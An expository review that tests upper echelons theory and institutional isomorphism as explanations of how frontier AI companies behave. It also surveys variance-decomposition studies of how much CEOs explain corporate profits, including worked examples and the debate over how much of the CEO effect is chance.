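# Upper Echelons Theory and Institutional Isomorphism as Explanations of How AI Companies Behave

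## The two theories and what each predicts

In upper echelons theory, which comes from management research, a company's choices and results depend on the values, experience and perceptions of its top managers. Institutional isomorphism, a term from sociology, is the process by which organisations in the same field become alike because they seek legitimacy, whether or not this makes them more efficient. An organisational field is the set of organisations that deal with and watch one another, including rivals, suppliers, customers, regulators and professional bodies.

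Frontier AI companies, which train some of the world's most capable AI models, offer evidence that seems to support both theories. Their leaders are famous and have strong public views about what AI will do, and some of them fell out with one another before founding rival firms, as upper echelons theory would lead us to expect of companies shaped by their leaders. The companies also sell to the same governments, hire one another's staff and publish similar safety policies, which fits institutional isomorphism. Which theory fits better affects how outsiders should try to influence these companies. If the leader explains most of what a company does, outsiders should care a great deal about who leads it and who can remove that person. If the field explains most of it, a new leader would soon act much like the old one, and outsiders would have more influence through laws, customers and professional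 norms.

### Leaders as filters

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) launched the theory by claiming that managers' backgrounds partly predict an organisation's strategic choices and performance. This went against the scholarship of the time, which explained how companies behave without reference to who ran them. *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) recounts that population ecologists, who study organisations much as biologists study species, thought companies too inert for managers to matter much, while institutional theorists stressed outside constraints and strategy researchers looked to the economics of the industry.

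Upper echelons theory starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people lack the knowledge and mental capacity to make fully rational decisions. Executives face far more information than they can take in. Hambrick and Mason described how managers filter this information in three steps. They look at only some parts of a situation, notice only a portion of what they look at, and interpret that portion in light of their past experience and values. They then act on that interpretation.

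When a rival releases a better product, a chief executive who rose through engineering may study its design, spot a weakness and decide to build something better. One who rose through sales may never look at the design, notice two lost customers and cut the price. Both respond sensibly to the situation as they perceive it. *Upper echelons theory* (Hambrick, 2007) restates the premise: executives' experiences, values and personalities shape how they interpret a situation, and that interpretation affects their choices. Leaders can therefore strongly influence a company while sincerely believing that they only followed the facts.

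Upper echelons theory is hard to test because few chief executives take psychological tests. Researchers mostly rely on observable characteristics instead: age, education, career, social background, financial position, and how much members of the top team differ in these. Bekos and Chari list several such findings. Younger managers tend to make riskier choices and invest more in research. Managers from production or accounting care more about efficiency, while those from marketing or research favour innovation and growth. New chief executives change strategy more than long-serving ones. Critics have rightly objected that a correlation between age and research spending does not reveal the mental process that connects them.

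Upper echelons theory is also hard to test on AI companies because there are only a handful of them. A founder still leads each of the best-known ones, so there is almost no leadership turnover that researchers could use to separate the leader's influence from the company's own. That leaves the leaders' statements and track records as evidence. Hindsight can distort how researchers read this evidence, since almost any decision can look typical of the person who made it.

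Hambrick and Mason also thought that the whole top team would predict a company's conduct better than the chief executive alone. Hambrick later qualified this because the members of many top teams deal with the chief executive but seldom with each other. In such a company, the people to study are those who make the decision in question. For the release of an AI model, that might mean the chief executive and the heads of research and safety, but not the head of finance. Hambrick and two co-authors added in 2005 that executives in very demanding jobs take more mental shortcuts and fall back on what they already know, so their choices should reflect their personalities more closely. If that is right, the pressure of a race between AI companies should make their leaders' quirks more visible.

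### Why organisations grow alike

In 1979, Walter Powell was a new assistant professor at Yale's management school. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) reports that Powell used to see students from his office window run into the bathrooms before job interviews in jeans and bright colours and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. They believed nobody would take them seriously otherwise. Powell and his colleague Paul DiMaggio had each already studied fields in which varied organisations had become more standardised, Powell in book publishing and DiMaggio in the theatres and museums of New England.

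*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted in 2000) took its title from the sociologist Max Weber, who had likened rational bureaucracy to an iron cage. Weber thought markets and the modern state drove the spread of bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the marketplace as its main drivers. They also argued that, paradoxically, once a field has formed, managers who rationally try to change their organisations make them more alike. They identified three pressures that cause this.

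Coercive pressure is pressure to conform from those an organisation depends on, such as governments, large customers and funders. For example, a small parts maker might get certified under the ISO quality management standards because the manufacturer it hopes to supply will not buy from it otherwise. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, list ISO certification as an example of coercive pressure, along with the accounting practices an organisation must adopt to qualify for a state grant.

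Mimetic pressure is the tendency of organisations to copy others that seem successful when they are unsure what works. DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, New York's public television station, during the Reagan-era budget cuts. The station had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make it seem modern. According to Harrison, the station then looked like any other broadcaster.

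Normative pressure comes from shared training, professional networks and staff who move between organisations. Accountants who were taught the same rules will keep the books in much the same way whoever employs them, and will think it improper to do otherwise.

The pressures are easier to define than to tell apart. WNET also felt coercive pressure, because it depended partly on government money and did not want to upset its critics in Washington. An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company may publish one because a government asked, because a rival has one, or because its researchers used to work for that rival and think any decent company should, and all of these could be true at once. In a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) listed the complaints he would now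 make as a reviewer of his own paper. One was that coercive pressure sounds a lot like resource dependence, the idea that organisations yield to whoever controls what they need. Another was that the paper did not settle what happens when the pressures conflict.

DiMaggio and Powell offered a dozen hypotheses about when organisations conform most. An organisation that depends heavily on another should come to resemble it, especially if it has few alternative suppliers or funders. Organisations should copy others more when their goals are ambiguous, and when their technology is so uncertain that nobody can say which methods produce which results. Hiring managers for their academic credentials should also increase conformity, as should active professional associations. Fields should become more uniform when their members have many dealings with the state.

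Frontier AI seems to meet most of these conditions. The companies rely on very few makers of advanced chips. Governments both regulate them and buy from them, and many of their researchers trained in the same university departments. "Beneficial AI" is a very ambiguous goal, and nobody has a settled method for establishing that a powerful model is safe. If institutional pressures affect companies in any industry, they should be detectable in this one.

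### Likeness that comes from competition

Competitive pressure from rivals seeking the same customers, staff and capital can also make companies alike, even when they give no thought to legitimacy. If one way of making a product is clearly cheaper, every surviving company will use it.

Powell's lecture summarised the 1983 argument, beginning with the case where competition is fierce and eliminates poor performers. Organisations in the same niche then become similar anyway, as the population ecologists had argued. The institutional explanation applies to other situations, and it requires a well-structured field plus at least one of the following: common sources of regulation, success that is ambiguous or unpredictable, or active professions.

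AI companies compete fiercely, but more on some things than on others, so it makes sense to ask separately for each kind of conduct whether institutional isomorphism applies. Customers can compare how well two models write software, and many will switch to the better one. They cannot easily compare how carefully two companies checked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies are therefore under strong market pressure to improve coding ability but weak pressure to do this kind of testing well, which leaves them more room to imitate each other's testing or to test for show.

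So similarity between companies is poor evidence alone for institutional isomorphism. A better test is whether a company would have lost customers, staff or money by acting differently, although this test is less clear when a large buyer sets the terms, because coercive and competitive pressure can then be the same thing. For example, the parts maker with its ISO certificate is under coercive pressure from a customer, but without the certificate it would also lose that customer to a certified rival.

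Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, notes that DiMaggio and Powell left competition out on purpose because they wanted an alternative to explanations based on it. He adds it back as a fourth mechanism, then argues that each of the four can also make organisations less alike. Power is his clearest example. The United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War, but colonial powers built institutions abroad that differed sharply from those at home because they did not want the two to be similar. By the same reasoning, a government that buys from several AI companies might prefer them to be different.

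A theory that can account for both convergence and divergence needs to specify in advance when to expect each, and Beckert treats finding those conditions as the main task. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that DiMaggio and Powell never settled in what respect organisations should become similar. Researchers who later tested the idea, on subjects including American schools, college textbooks and British public organisations, therefore had to choose their own measures. Three decades later, Boxenbaum and Jonsson still found it hard to judge how well the evidence supported the proposition, and they asked for a version that evidence could refute.

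### Policy on paper and practice

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which predates the 1983 paper, offers one answer to the question of how organisations are similar. It separates an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and stated policies) from its daily work. Organisations adopt much of their formal structure because society regards it as proper. But that structure may be inefficient, or may conflict with another structure that society also regards as proper. Many organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means adopting a policy on paper while leaving practice largely unchanged.

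Meyer and Rowan expected companies in one industry to have similar formal structures but differ a good deal in what they do. They also expected these organisations to avoid close inspection, since it would expose the gap between structure and practice. In one of their examples, hospitals define their job as treating patients, which is easier to demonstrate than curing them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this decoupling as fraud, because the people inside often believe in the policy and work hard informally to make things turn out well.

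Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan counted schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units among such organisations. They placed producers whose customers can inspect the goods at the other end of the scale. An AI company belongs at both ends, because customers test its product every day but mostly take its safety work on trust.

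Decoupling means the two theories can both be right about the same company. Pressure from its field could lead the company to adopt a safety framework, and its leader could determine how seriously anyone there takes it.

### How much room a leader has

The two theories are linked by managerial discretion, or how much freedom of choice a company's top managers have. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the concept in 1987 to reconcile the view that managers hardly mattered with the view that they were free to choose their company's strategy. A company's behavior should reflect its managers' characteristics when they have a lot of discretion, and hardly reflect them when they have little.

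Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, set out the three sources of discretion in the 1987 model, which are the industry, the organisation and the manager. Managers have more discretion in industries where competitors' products differ widely, the market is growing and demand is volatile. They have less where the industry is concentrated or heavily regulated, or where suppliers or buyers are powerful. Inside the organisation, age, size, an ingrained culture, strong internal factions and large sunk investments narrow the options, while spare cash and talent widen them. Managers who tolerate ambiguity and believe they control events see more options than others in the same job, and a strong personal power base helps them act on those options.

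Some evidence supports this. Bekos and Chari cite one study in which the top team's characteristics influenced strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas, and another in which chief executives affected performance more in the United States than in Japan. In *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997) used computer analysis of letters to shareholders to compare what companies in 14 industries paid attention to. Letters were less alike within industries that allowed more discretion. This bears directly on the first step of the upper echelons argument, that managers differ in what they notice, but letters to shareholders are polished and may reflect how companies present themselves more than what their managers think.

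Wangrow and colleagues were less satisfied with the literature as a whole. They found that few studies had tested discretion as Hambrick and Finkelstein described it, and that most had used industry features as a proxy for it, paying little attention to the organisation or the person. For AI companies, that proxy gives an unclear answer. The market is growing fast and its direction is uncertain, which should give leaders considerable freedom. But the companies have also committed enormous sums to data centres and depend on a small number of suppliers and investors, which should limit that freedom. Discretion probably varies by decision. For example, a leader may be free to cancel a product but unable to stop buying chips.

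Discretion can also change over time. In *Isomorphism in Reverse*, Hambrick, Finkelstein and colleagues (2004) used institutional theory itself to explain why companies within American industries had been growing less alike and their managers had been gaining discretion. When outside pressures weaken, leaders have more influence over what their companies do.

### Rival predictions

The table compares the two theories and includes competition as a third column because competition often produces the same pattern as institutional isomorphism.

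| | Upper echelons theory | Institutional isomorphism | Competition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between companies | Wide, and in line with differences between the leaders | Narrow, at least in formal policy | Narrow where customers can compare results |
| Trend over time | No general trend; differences last about as long as the leaders do | Convergence as the field matures | Convergence on whatever sells, or a split into niches |
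| After a change of leader | Conduct shifts towards the newcomer's values and experience | Little changes | Little changes, unless the newcomer is better at the job |
| Who moves first | The company whose leader cares most about the matter | The company most dependent on whoever applies the pressure; under uncertainty, a prominent company moves and others copy it | The company with most to gain |
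| Whether practice follows policy | Yes, if the leader believes in the policy | Often not, if outsiders cannot easily check | Only where customers would notice |

Some rows are better tests than others. A narrow spread is weak evidence against upper echelons theory if the leaders themselves are alike. Leaders who trained in the same places and worked in the same laboratories may well be alike. In that case normative pressure works by shaping how the leaders think, and the two theories become hard to separate even in principle.

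Even a change of leader, which seems the cleanest test, often can't separate the CEO's influence from the board's. Boards often replace a chief executive because they already want a different course, so they are partly responsible for the shift that follows. The large literature on leadership changes defines the CEO effect as the share of the variation in an outcome across companies and years that is statistically associated with who is CEO.

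The row on who moves first can support both theories, since one leader's conviction may produce a policy that the other companies then copy. The row on practice is probably the most informative for AI safety, and also the hardest to fill in, because it requires evidence from inside the companies.

### Who runs and controls the AI companies

As of December 2026, a founder leads each of the main American frontier AI companies, but the founders differ in who can overrule them. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company through its power to appoint the board, and Microsoft owns a large minority stake. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which he founded with other former OpenAI staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of its directors. Demis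 Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it, so he answers to Alphabet's chief executive. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Elon Musk runs xAI, the maker of Grok, and controls it through his rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. On ownership alone, Musk and Zuckerberg have the most discretion of the five, since no board or shareholder can easily remove either of them.

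## How much CEOs explain in American corporations, 1950 to 2009

Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how much chief executives matter. They use variance decomposition, a statistical method that divides the variation in an outcome among sources such as year, industry, company and CEO. The outcome is nearly always a measure of profit, most often return on assets, which is a company's net income divided by its total assets. After allowing for the economy, the industry and the company itself, researchers check whether a company's results differ under different CEOs, without considering what those CEOs believe or where they trained.

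### Dividing up the variation

The data list each company's profit and CEO for each year. In sequential analysis of variance, the oldest version of the method, researchers predict profit in four rounds. They begin with the calendar year alone, which accounts for booms and recessions. Then they add the industry, then the company, and finally the CEO. Each round explains more of the variation in profit than the one before, and researchers credit the increase to the factor they just added. The variation left after the fourth round is unexplained.

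In a simple example of the arithmetic, firms A and B are in the same industry and the economy is steady, so year and industry explain none of the differences in returns. Each firm replaces its CEO after the second year. The figures are returns on assets, in percent.

| | Year 1 (first CEO) | Year 2 (first CEO) | Year 3 (second CEO) | Year 4 (second CEO) | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
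| Firm A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Firm B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The average of all eight figures is 5.5. Their total variation, the sum of their squared distances from that average, is 98.

Predicting each figure from the firm alone means guessing 8 for every year of firm A and 3 for every year of firm B. Each guess is 2.5 away from 5.5. The square of 2.5 is 6.25, and the eight squares add up to 50. The firm therefore accounts for 50 of the 98, or 51%.

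The next step adds the CEO. Firm A averaged 5 under its first CEO and 11 under its second, each 3 points from the firm's average. Firm B averaged 2 and then 4, each 1 point from its average. Squaring these distances and summing them over four years gives 4 × 9 = 36 for firm A and 4 × 1 = 4 for firm B. The CEO effect is 40 of the 98, or 41%. Each of the eight yearly figures is 1 point from the average for its CEO, which leaves 8 of the 98, or 8%, unexplained.

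Nine tenths of the CEO effect here comes from firm A. A single percentage for a whole economy can likewise come mostly from a few companies that changed dramatically under new leaders, while many others barely changed.

### Companies with only one CEO

Suppose instead that each firm had kept the same CEO for all four years, with the same profits. The average for firm A and the average for its CEO are now both 8. Whichever the researcher enters first, the firm or the CEO, accounts for 50, and the other adds nothing. The data fit both explanations equally well, and adding more firms of this kind wouldn't separate the two effects.

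Researchers usually leave such cases out. In *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2014) dropped the few CEOs who had served for all 20 years of their data. In *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022) removed every company with only one CEO in the period. These exclusions make statistical sense, but they remove founders who never leave, who should matter most according to upper echelons theory. The same rule would exclude Anthropic, Meta and xAI, since each has had one chief executive from the start.

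Researchers can get around the problem by studying executives who have run two companies and checking whether the results followed the person. Mackey (2008), in *The effect of CEOs on firm performance*, tried this with 51 companies and found a CEO effect of 29.2%, well above most earlier estimates. But only about 5 to 7% of the CEOs in Mackey's wider sample had led more than one company, and Mackey thought they were unusual because they had done strikingly well in their first CEO job and the companies that hired them next wanted someone who would make a difference.

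### Sixty years of American companies

*Leadership and Organizational Performance* (Lieberson and O'Connor, 1972) gave the first well-known estimate. It covered 167 large American companies in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. CEOs accounted for 14.5% of the variation in return on sales, which is net income divided by revenue.

Researchers disagreed about whether that was a lot. Lieberson and O'Connor wrote both that an emphasis on leadership might overlook "far more powerful environmental influences" and that leadership does matter. According to Hambrick and Quigley, later writers took whichever reading suited them. Some organisation theorists cited the study as proof that industry and company matter far more than the leader, while Thomas (1988) argued that it and its successors had shown all along that individual leaders make a difference.

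The coding of leadership changes was also rough. American companies rarely used the title "chief executive officer" before the mid-1970s, so Lieberson and O'Connor recorded a change whenever a company had a new president or chairman. Some of those changes must have left the same person in charge.

Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, re-examined the period with better records and a much longer span. They wanted to explain why the reputation of American CEOs had changed. In the 1950s, observers saw CEOs as bland and interchangeable. By the 1990s, CEOs were celebrities with enormous pay, and boards were much quicker to fire them. One explanation is that the public had come to believe in a "romance of leadership", crediting or blaming leaders for whatever happens to their organisations. Quigley and Hambrick tested another, that CEOs seemed more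 important because they had become more important.

They randomly drew 30 industries, half of which had lasted the full 60 years, from all those outside finance that had at least four sizeable companies for ten years in a row. They then took up to 30 companies from each industry. This gave them 1,015 companies, 2,732 CEOs and 18,467 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year). For the years before 1975, they looked up each company's president and chairman in a directory, then searched newspapers and company filings to see which of the two was in charge.

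The table shows their results for return on assets. Every row except the last comes from the sequential method. The last comes from multilevel modelling, which accounts for the grouping of years by CEO and of CEOs by company.

| Share of variation in return on assets | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
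| CEO | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| CEO, by multilevel modelling | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |

The CEO effect doubled under the sequential method and rose by about two thirds under the multilevel one. It also rose on both other measures that Quigley and Hambrick tried. For return on sales, it rose from 4.1% to 16.2% under the sequential method, while the industry share fell from 38.7% to 3.7%. For the ratio of market value to book value, the CEO effect rose from 7.4% to 13.8%.

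To check that their result didn't depend on where they divided the three periods, Quigley and Hambrick repeated the analysis for every 20-year window from 1950–1969 to 1990–2009 and averaged the results across measures and methods. The CEO effect stayed at around 10 to 12% for windows that ended before the mid-1980s, then rose to 15 to 17% for those that ended in the 1990s and about 20% for later ones, with a slight dip at the very end. The pattern held when they kept only the 15 industries that had lasted throughout, and when they dropped companies with a single CEO. The rise also wasn't due to CEOs being in the data for longer, since the average was between five and six years in each period.

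The rise looks solid, but the unexplained remainder grew three times as much. Between the first period and the last, the share explained by year, industry and company together fell by about 32 percentage points, while the CEO share rose by 8 and the unexplained remainder by 24. Profits had become much harder to predict from these four factors. Quigley and Hambrick attribute this to greater volatility and a much wider spread of results, as the standard deviation of return on assets among companies, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average, tripled from 3.7 to 11.6 points. Quigley and Hambrick accept that such conditions also feed the romance of leadership, because people look for heroes and villains when there are more extreme winners and losers and the causes are obscure.

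They suggest three reasons for the growing CEO effect but don't test them. From the late 1970s, shareholders pushed CEOs to take bigger risks. Competition and technological change sped up, so good and bad judgement had larger consequences. CEOs also had more options, including foreign markets, offshoring and alliances. All three amount to more managerial discretion, which fits the earlier finding in *Isomorphism in Reverse* that American companies had been growing less alike.

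### Why the estimates differ

The share credited to the CEO depends heavily on the order of entry. In the two-firm example, a researcher who entered the CEO before the firm would credit the CEO with 90 of the 98, or 92%, and the firm with nothing, because identifying the CEO also identifies the firm. Researchers nearly always enter the CEO last. Hambrick and Quigley defend this order on the ground that CEOs control their circumstances less than their circumstances control them. That is reasonable for a manager who takes over an old company, but much less so for a founder, who created many of the circumstances.

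Nesting is a subtler problem. Firm A's average of 8 rests on only two CEOs and would have been different with two others, so part of the gap between firms A and B may reflect whom each happened to hire. The sequential method attributes that part to the company, while multilevel modelling estimates its size and attributes it to the CEO. For the two firms, a standard calculation puts the variance at 7.5 between companies, 9 between CEOs of the same company, and 2 from year to year. The CEO share becomes 9 out of 18.5, or 49%, and the company share falls to 41%. Two firms are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the shift is in the same direction as in the American data. Quigley and Graffin (2017) consider multilevel modelling the more appropriate method for this reason.

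Hambrick and Quigley's more basic objection was that both methods judge CEOs against an average that the CEOs themselves helped to produce. If a company earns 4% for five years, 8% for ten years under a new CEO, and 4% for five years under a third, its 20-year average is 6%. The middle CEO doubled the return but appears only 2 points better than average. If the third CEO had kept earning 8% because the middle CEO left the company in good shape, the average would be 7%, and the middle CEO would appear only 1 point better.

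Their alternative, the "CEO in context" technique, replaces these averages with measures of the conditions each CEO faced. For the industry, they use the profitability of all the other companies that year. For the company, they use its profitability in the two years before the CEO started and its market valuation at that point, relative to the industry. They applied all three methods to the same 315 American companies and 830 CEOs from 1992 to 2011. The CEO effect on return on assets was 16.3% by the sequential method, 20.4% by multilevel modelling and 38.5% by the CEO in context technique.

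IBM is the main example. Lou Gerstner took over in 1993, when the company was losing money, and won wide credit for saving it. His successor, Sam Palmisano, inherited a healthy business, and IBM earned more under him. The sequential method compares both men with IBM's long-run average, so it puts Gerstner 3.7 points below expectation, in the bottom quarter of all the CEOs. The new technique puts him 6 points above expectation, in the top tenth.

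The technique handles Gerstner better, but it has its own bias. About four fifths of the increase in the CEO share, from 16.3% to 38.5%, came from the company share, which fell from 29.8% to 12.1%. Hambrick and Quigley deny that their method automatically shifts credit to CEOs, since a CEO who only matched the performance they inherited would show no effect. Their own estimates cast doubt on this, because an extra point of inherited profitability predicts only about a quarter of a point in later years. If a company beats its rivals by ten points under one CEO after another, thanks to an old patent or a famous brand, inherited profitability accounts for under three of those points and the valuation for perhaps a few more. The method credits the rest to each CEO in turn, even though performance did not change when the CEO did.

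Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, repeated the analysis on 33,996 firm-years, about seven times as many as the original. They broadly confirmed the high CEO effect but found a larger company effect. Adding hundreds of separate CEOs to a model improves its fit even if the CEOs have no influence. When Keller and colleagues corrected for this, the CEO effect fell markedly, to about a third of the variation. The effect tended to be smaller in larger companies and for CEOs with longer tenures. Some critics go further and attribute most of the CEO effect, however measured, to chance.

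Because these methods differ so much, no single percentage is very reliable. Comparisons that use one method throughout are more reliable, so the rise since 1950 is more convincing than the figure for any one period.

### Country, industry and ownership

If discretion determines how much leaders matter, the CEO effect should be larger where CEOs have more freedom. In *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives* (2007), Crossland and Hambrick compared the United States, Germany and Japan. They expected national values, ownership and board powers to constrain CEOs more in some countries than in others, and found a far larger CEO effect in American companies than in Japanese ones. Their follow-up, *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011), covered 15 countries and again linked greater discretion to a larger CEO effect.

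The national figures are shaky. The 2011 study put the CEO effect on return on assets at 9.9% in Sweden, based on just 25 very large companies. Quigley, Chirico and Baù later studied 178 listed Swedish companies over 17 years and found an effect of 16.6%, slightly more than the 15.5% the 2011 study reported for the United States.

Evidence on whether the CEO effect varies by industry is mixed. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger effect in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and generally larger effects where companies advertised heavily. Hambrick and Quigley sorted industries by how much discretion experts thought managers had, with computers near the top and natural gas pipelines at the bottom. Their technique gave CEO effects of 28.3%, 35.0% and 42.4% for low, medium and high discretion, while the older methods gave the lowest figure for the medium group. Hambrick and Quigley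 took this as support for their technique, but it is support only for readers who already accept the theory of discretion.

Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, found the largest CEO effect in mining and minerals, nearly twice that in food and clothing. This fits the theory poorly, because a mining company can do little to distinguish its copper from a competitor's. However, their model had no term for the calendar year, so some of the effect attributed to CEOs may have come from commodity booms during their tenure. They also measured the other top managers, whom Hambrick and Mason had wanted researchers to study alongside the CEO. On average, CEOs accounted for 9.8% of the variation and the other managers for 7.4%, a difference that was only weakly significant.

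The clearest contrast is between private and listed companies. Swedish law requires both to report their finances to the government, which let Quigley and colleagues compare those with more than 250 employees. The CEO effect on return on assets was 23.8% in private companies and 16.6% in listed ones. When they matched 174 companies of each type by industry, size and profitability, the gap was wider, at 27.6% against 16.4%, and the share explained by the company was less than half as large in the private group.

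The reason for this is unclear. CEOs of private companies avoid quarterly earnings targets and much of the regulation that listed companies face, so they may have more freedom. But the private companies had more debt and less spare cash, which should have restricted their CEOs, and they took fewer strategic risks. Quigley and colleagues acknowledge that CEOs of private companies may simply vary more in ability.

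### What the percentage means

A CEO effect of 15.7% means that differences between CEOs account for 15.7% of the variation in profits, not that CEOs produced 15.7% of profits. If every company had an equally brilliant CEO, the effect would be zero, even if those companies would all have gone bankrupt under anyone else. Unusually bad CEOs raise the effect as much as unusually good ones, so a large effect doesn't mean that CEOs are good at their jobs.

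Percentages of variance can also make an effect seem smaller than it is, because variance is calculated from squared distances. Taking the square root converts it back to ordinary units. The square root of 0.157 is about 0.4, so the spread associated with CEOs is about 40% as wide as the whole spread of returns. For American companies in 1990–2009, that is between 4 and 5 points of return on assets, although a few extreme companies probably inflate the figure. Most CEOs are much closer to what their circumstances predict. In Sweden, 62% of CEOs at listed companies and 52% of those at private ones were within 2 points of that prediction.

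The percentage also does not establish cause. Boards often replace a CEO after poor results, and some companies would have recovered anyway. Because the percentage describes past profits, it may also be of little use for forecasting. *Contextualized CEO Effect* notes recent evidence that the CEO effect is negligible when researchers test their models on data they did not use to build them.

For upper echelons theory, the main limitation is that the method cannot show which qualities make a CEO's results distinctive, as Quigley and Hambrick acknowledge. A sizeable CEO effect supports the theory's premise that leaders have some influence, but it doesn't test the claim that this influence comes from their values and experience. Hambrick and Quigley describe a study that went further. The accounting researchers Bamber, Jiang and Wang estimated how accurately individual CEOs forecast earnings,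 then compared the estimates with the CEOs' careers. CEOs with a background in accounting or finance were more accurate.

These numbers don't weaken the case for institutional isomorphism, even though the industry share collapsed. DiMaggio and Powell wrote about how organisations are structured and run, and companies with near-identical policies can earn very different profits. To test the two theories against each other, researchers have to decompose the variation in something companies choose to do, as some have since done with social responsibility.

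## How much of the CEO effect is chance

Variance decomposition can produce a CEO effect even when CEOs have no influence. Markus Fitza, a management researcher then at Texas A&M University, showed this in 2014 with data from 1993 to 2012 on what Carrier Management (2015) described as the 1,500 largest American firms. Using real returns on assets, he found a CEO effect of 17.7%, in line with earlier work. He then replaced the returns with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, leaving every year, industry, company and CEO in place. The CEO effect still averaged 13.3% over 100 trials, even though no CEO could have influenced the numbers. Quigley and Graffin (2017) report Fitza's figures in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, then dispute them.

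Fitza took 13.3% as the CEO effect the method would report if profits were random. Most of his trials gave figures between 12.8% and 13.8%, and he concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in profits could clearly be distinguished from chance. If he was right, about three quarters of the usual CEO effect is an artefact of the method.

### Why random numbers produce a CEO effect

The artefact comes from dummy variables, the yes-or-no variables that researchers add to a model to give each CEO a separate average. Separate averages always fit the data they came from at least as well as one overall average does. Suppose you roll a die eight times and credit the first four rolls to one "CEO" and the last four to another. The two averages will usually differ, and the difference will count as a CEO effect.

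Its expected size follows a simple rule. Among N random observations there are N − 1 independent differences from the overall average, and each dummy variable absorbs one of them. So in random data:

chance baseline = added dummy variables ÷ (observations − 1)

The number of dummy variables added for CEOs is the number of CEOs minus the number of companies, because the model already includes each company's average. A company that had three CEOs needs only two dummy variables, since its overall average and its averages under the first two CEOs determine its average under the third.

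Quigley and Graffin rebuilt Fitza's sample and repeated his random trials, which makes it possible to check the rule. Their sample had 20,348 firm-years over 20 years and covered 213 industries, 1,399 companies and 3,627 CEOs.

| Factor | Added dummy variables | Baseline by the rule | Average in 100 random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 20 − 1 = 19 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 213 − 1 = 212 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
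| Company | 1,399 − 213 = 1,186 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| CEO | 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Quigley and Graffin's CEO baseline was lower than Fitza's because they left out CEOs who served only one year. A dummy variable fits a single observation perfectly, so these CEOs add a lot of spurious fit. When they put these CEOs back, the baseline rose to about 13.0% and the CEO effect in the real data rose from 18.0% to 19.5%.

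The rule may also explain why Fitza's paper reported only 2,634 CEOs for 1,425 companies. Quigley and Graffin suspected a typing error, since every company in the sample needed at least two CEOs. Dividing 2,634 by 19,745 (Fitza's firm-years minus one) gives 13.3%, which is his own baseline, so he probably counted the added dummy variables instead of the CEOs.

The chance baseline is high when there are few observations per CEO. In the earlier two-firm example, four CEOs had eight yearly figures between them, so the baseline is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%, compared with a measured CEO effect of 41%. The same arithmetic applies whenever differences, including those in AI models' test scores, are attributed to companies or their leaders.

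### How much to subtract

Quigley and Graffin accepted that random numbers produce a CEO effect but thought Fitza had misread what this implied for real profits. He had subtracted the entire CEO effect found in random data, which removes too much, because dummy variables can only pick up spurious fit from the random part of the variation. All the variation in Fitza's simulated data was random, but in the real data, year, industry and company explained over a third of it before CEOs were added to the model.

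The usual correction is adjusted R-squared. R-squared is the share of variation that a model explains, and the adjusted version penalises the model for each variable it uses:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 − number of dummy variables)

Without CEOs, the model has 1,417 dummy variables and explains 37.7% of the variation, or 33% after the formula's adjustment. With CEOs, it has 3,645 dummy variables and explains 55.6%, or 46% after adjustment. The CEO effect is the difference between the adjusted figures, 13.0%. The unadjusted effect was 18.0%, so the adjustment removes 5 points, whereas Fitza's approach would have removed 11. In the random data, the adjusted CEO effect was zero, as it should be.

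Quigley and Graffin also used multilevel modelling, which compares the differences between CEOs with the year-to-year variation under the same CEO. In their sample, the year-to-year variance was 32 and CEOs had 5.6 years of data on average, so noise alone would give the CEOs' averages a variance of about 32 ÷ 5.6, or 5.7. Only variance beyond that counts as the CEO effect. It came to 13.7 out of a total of 62.8, or 21.8%, compared with 0.1% in the random data.

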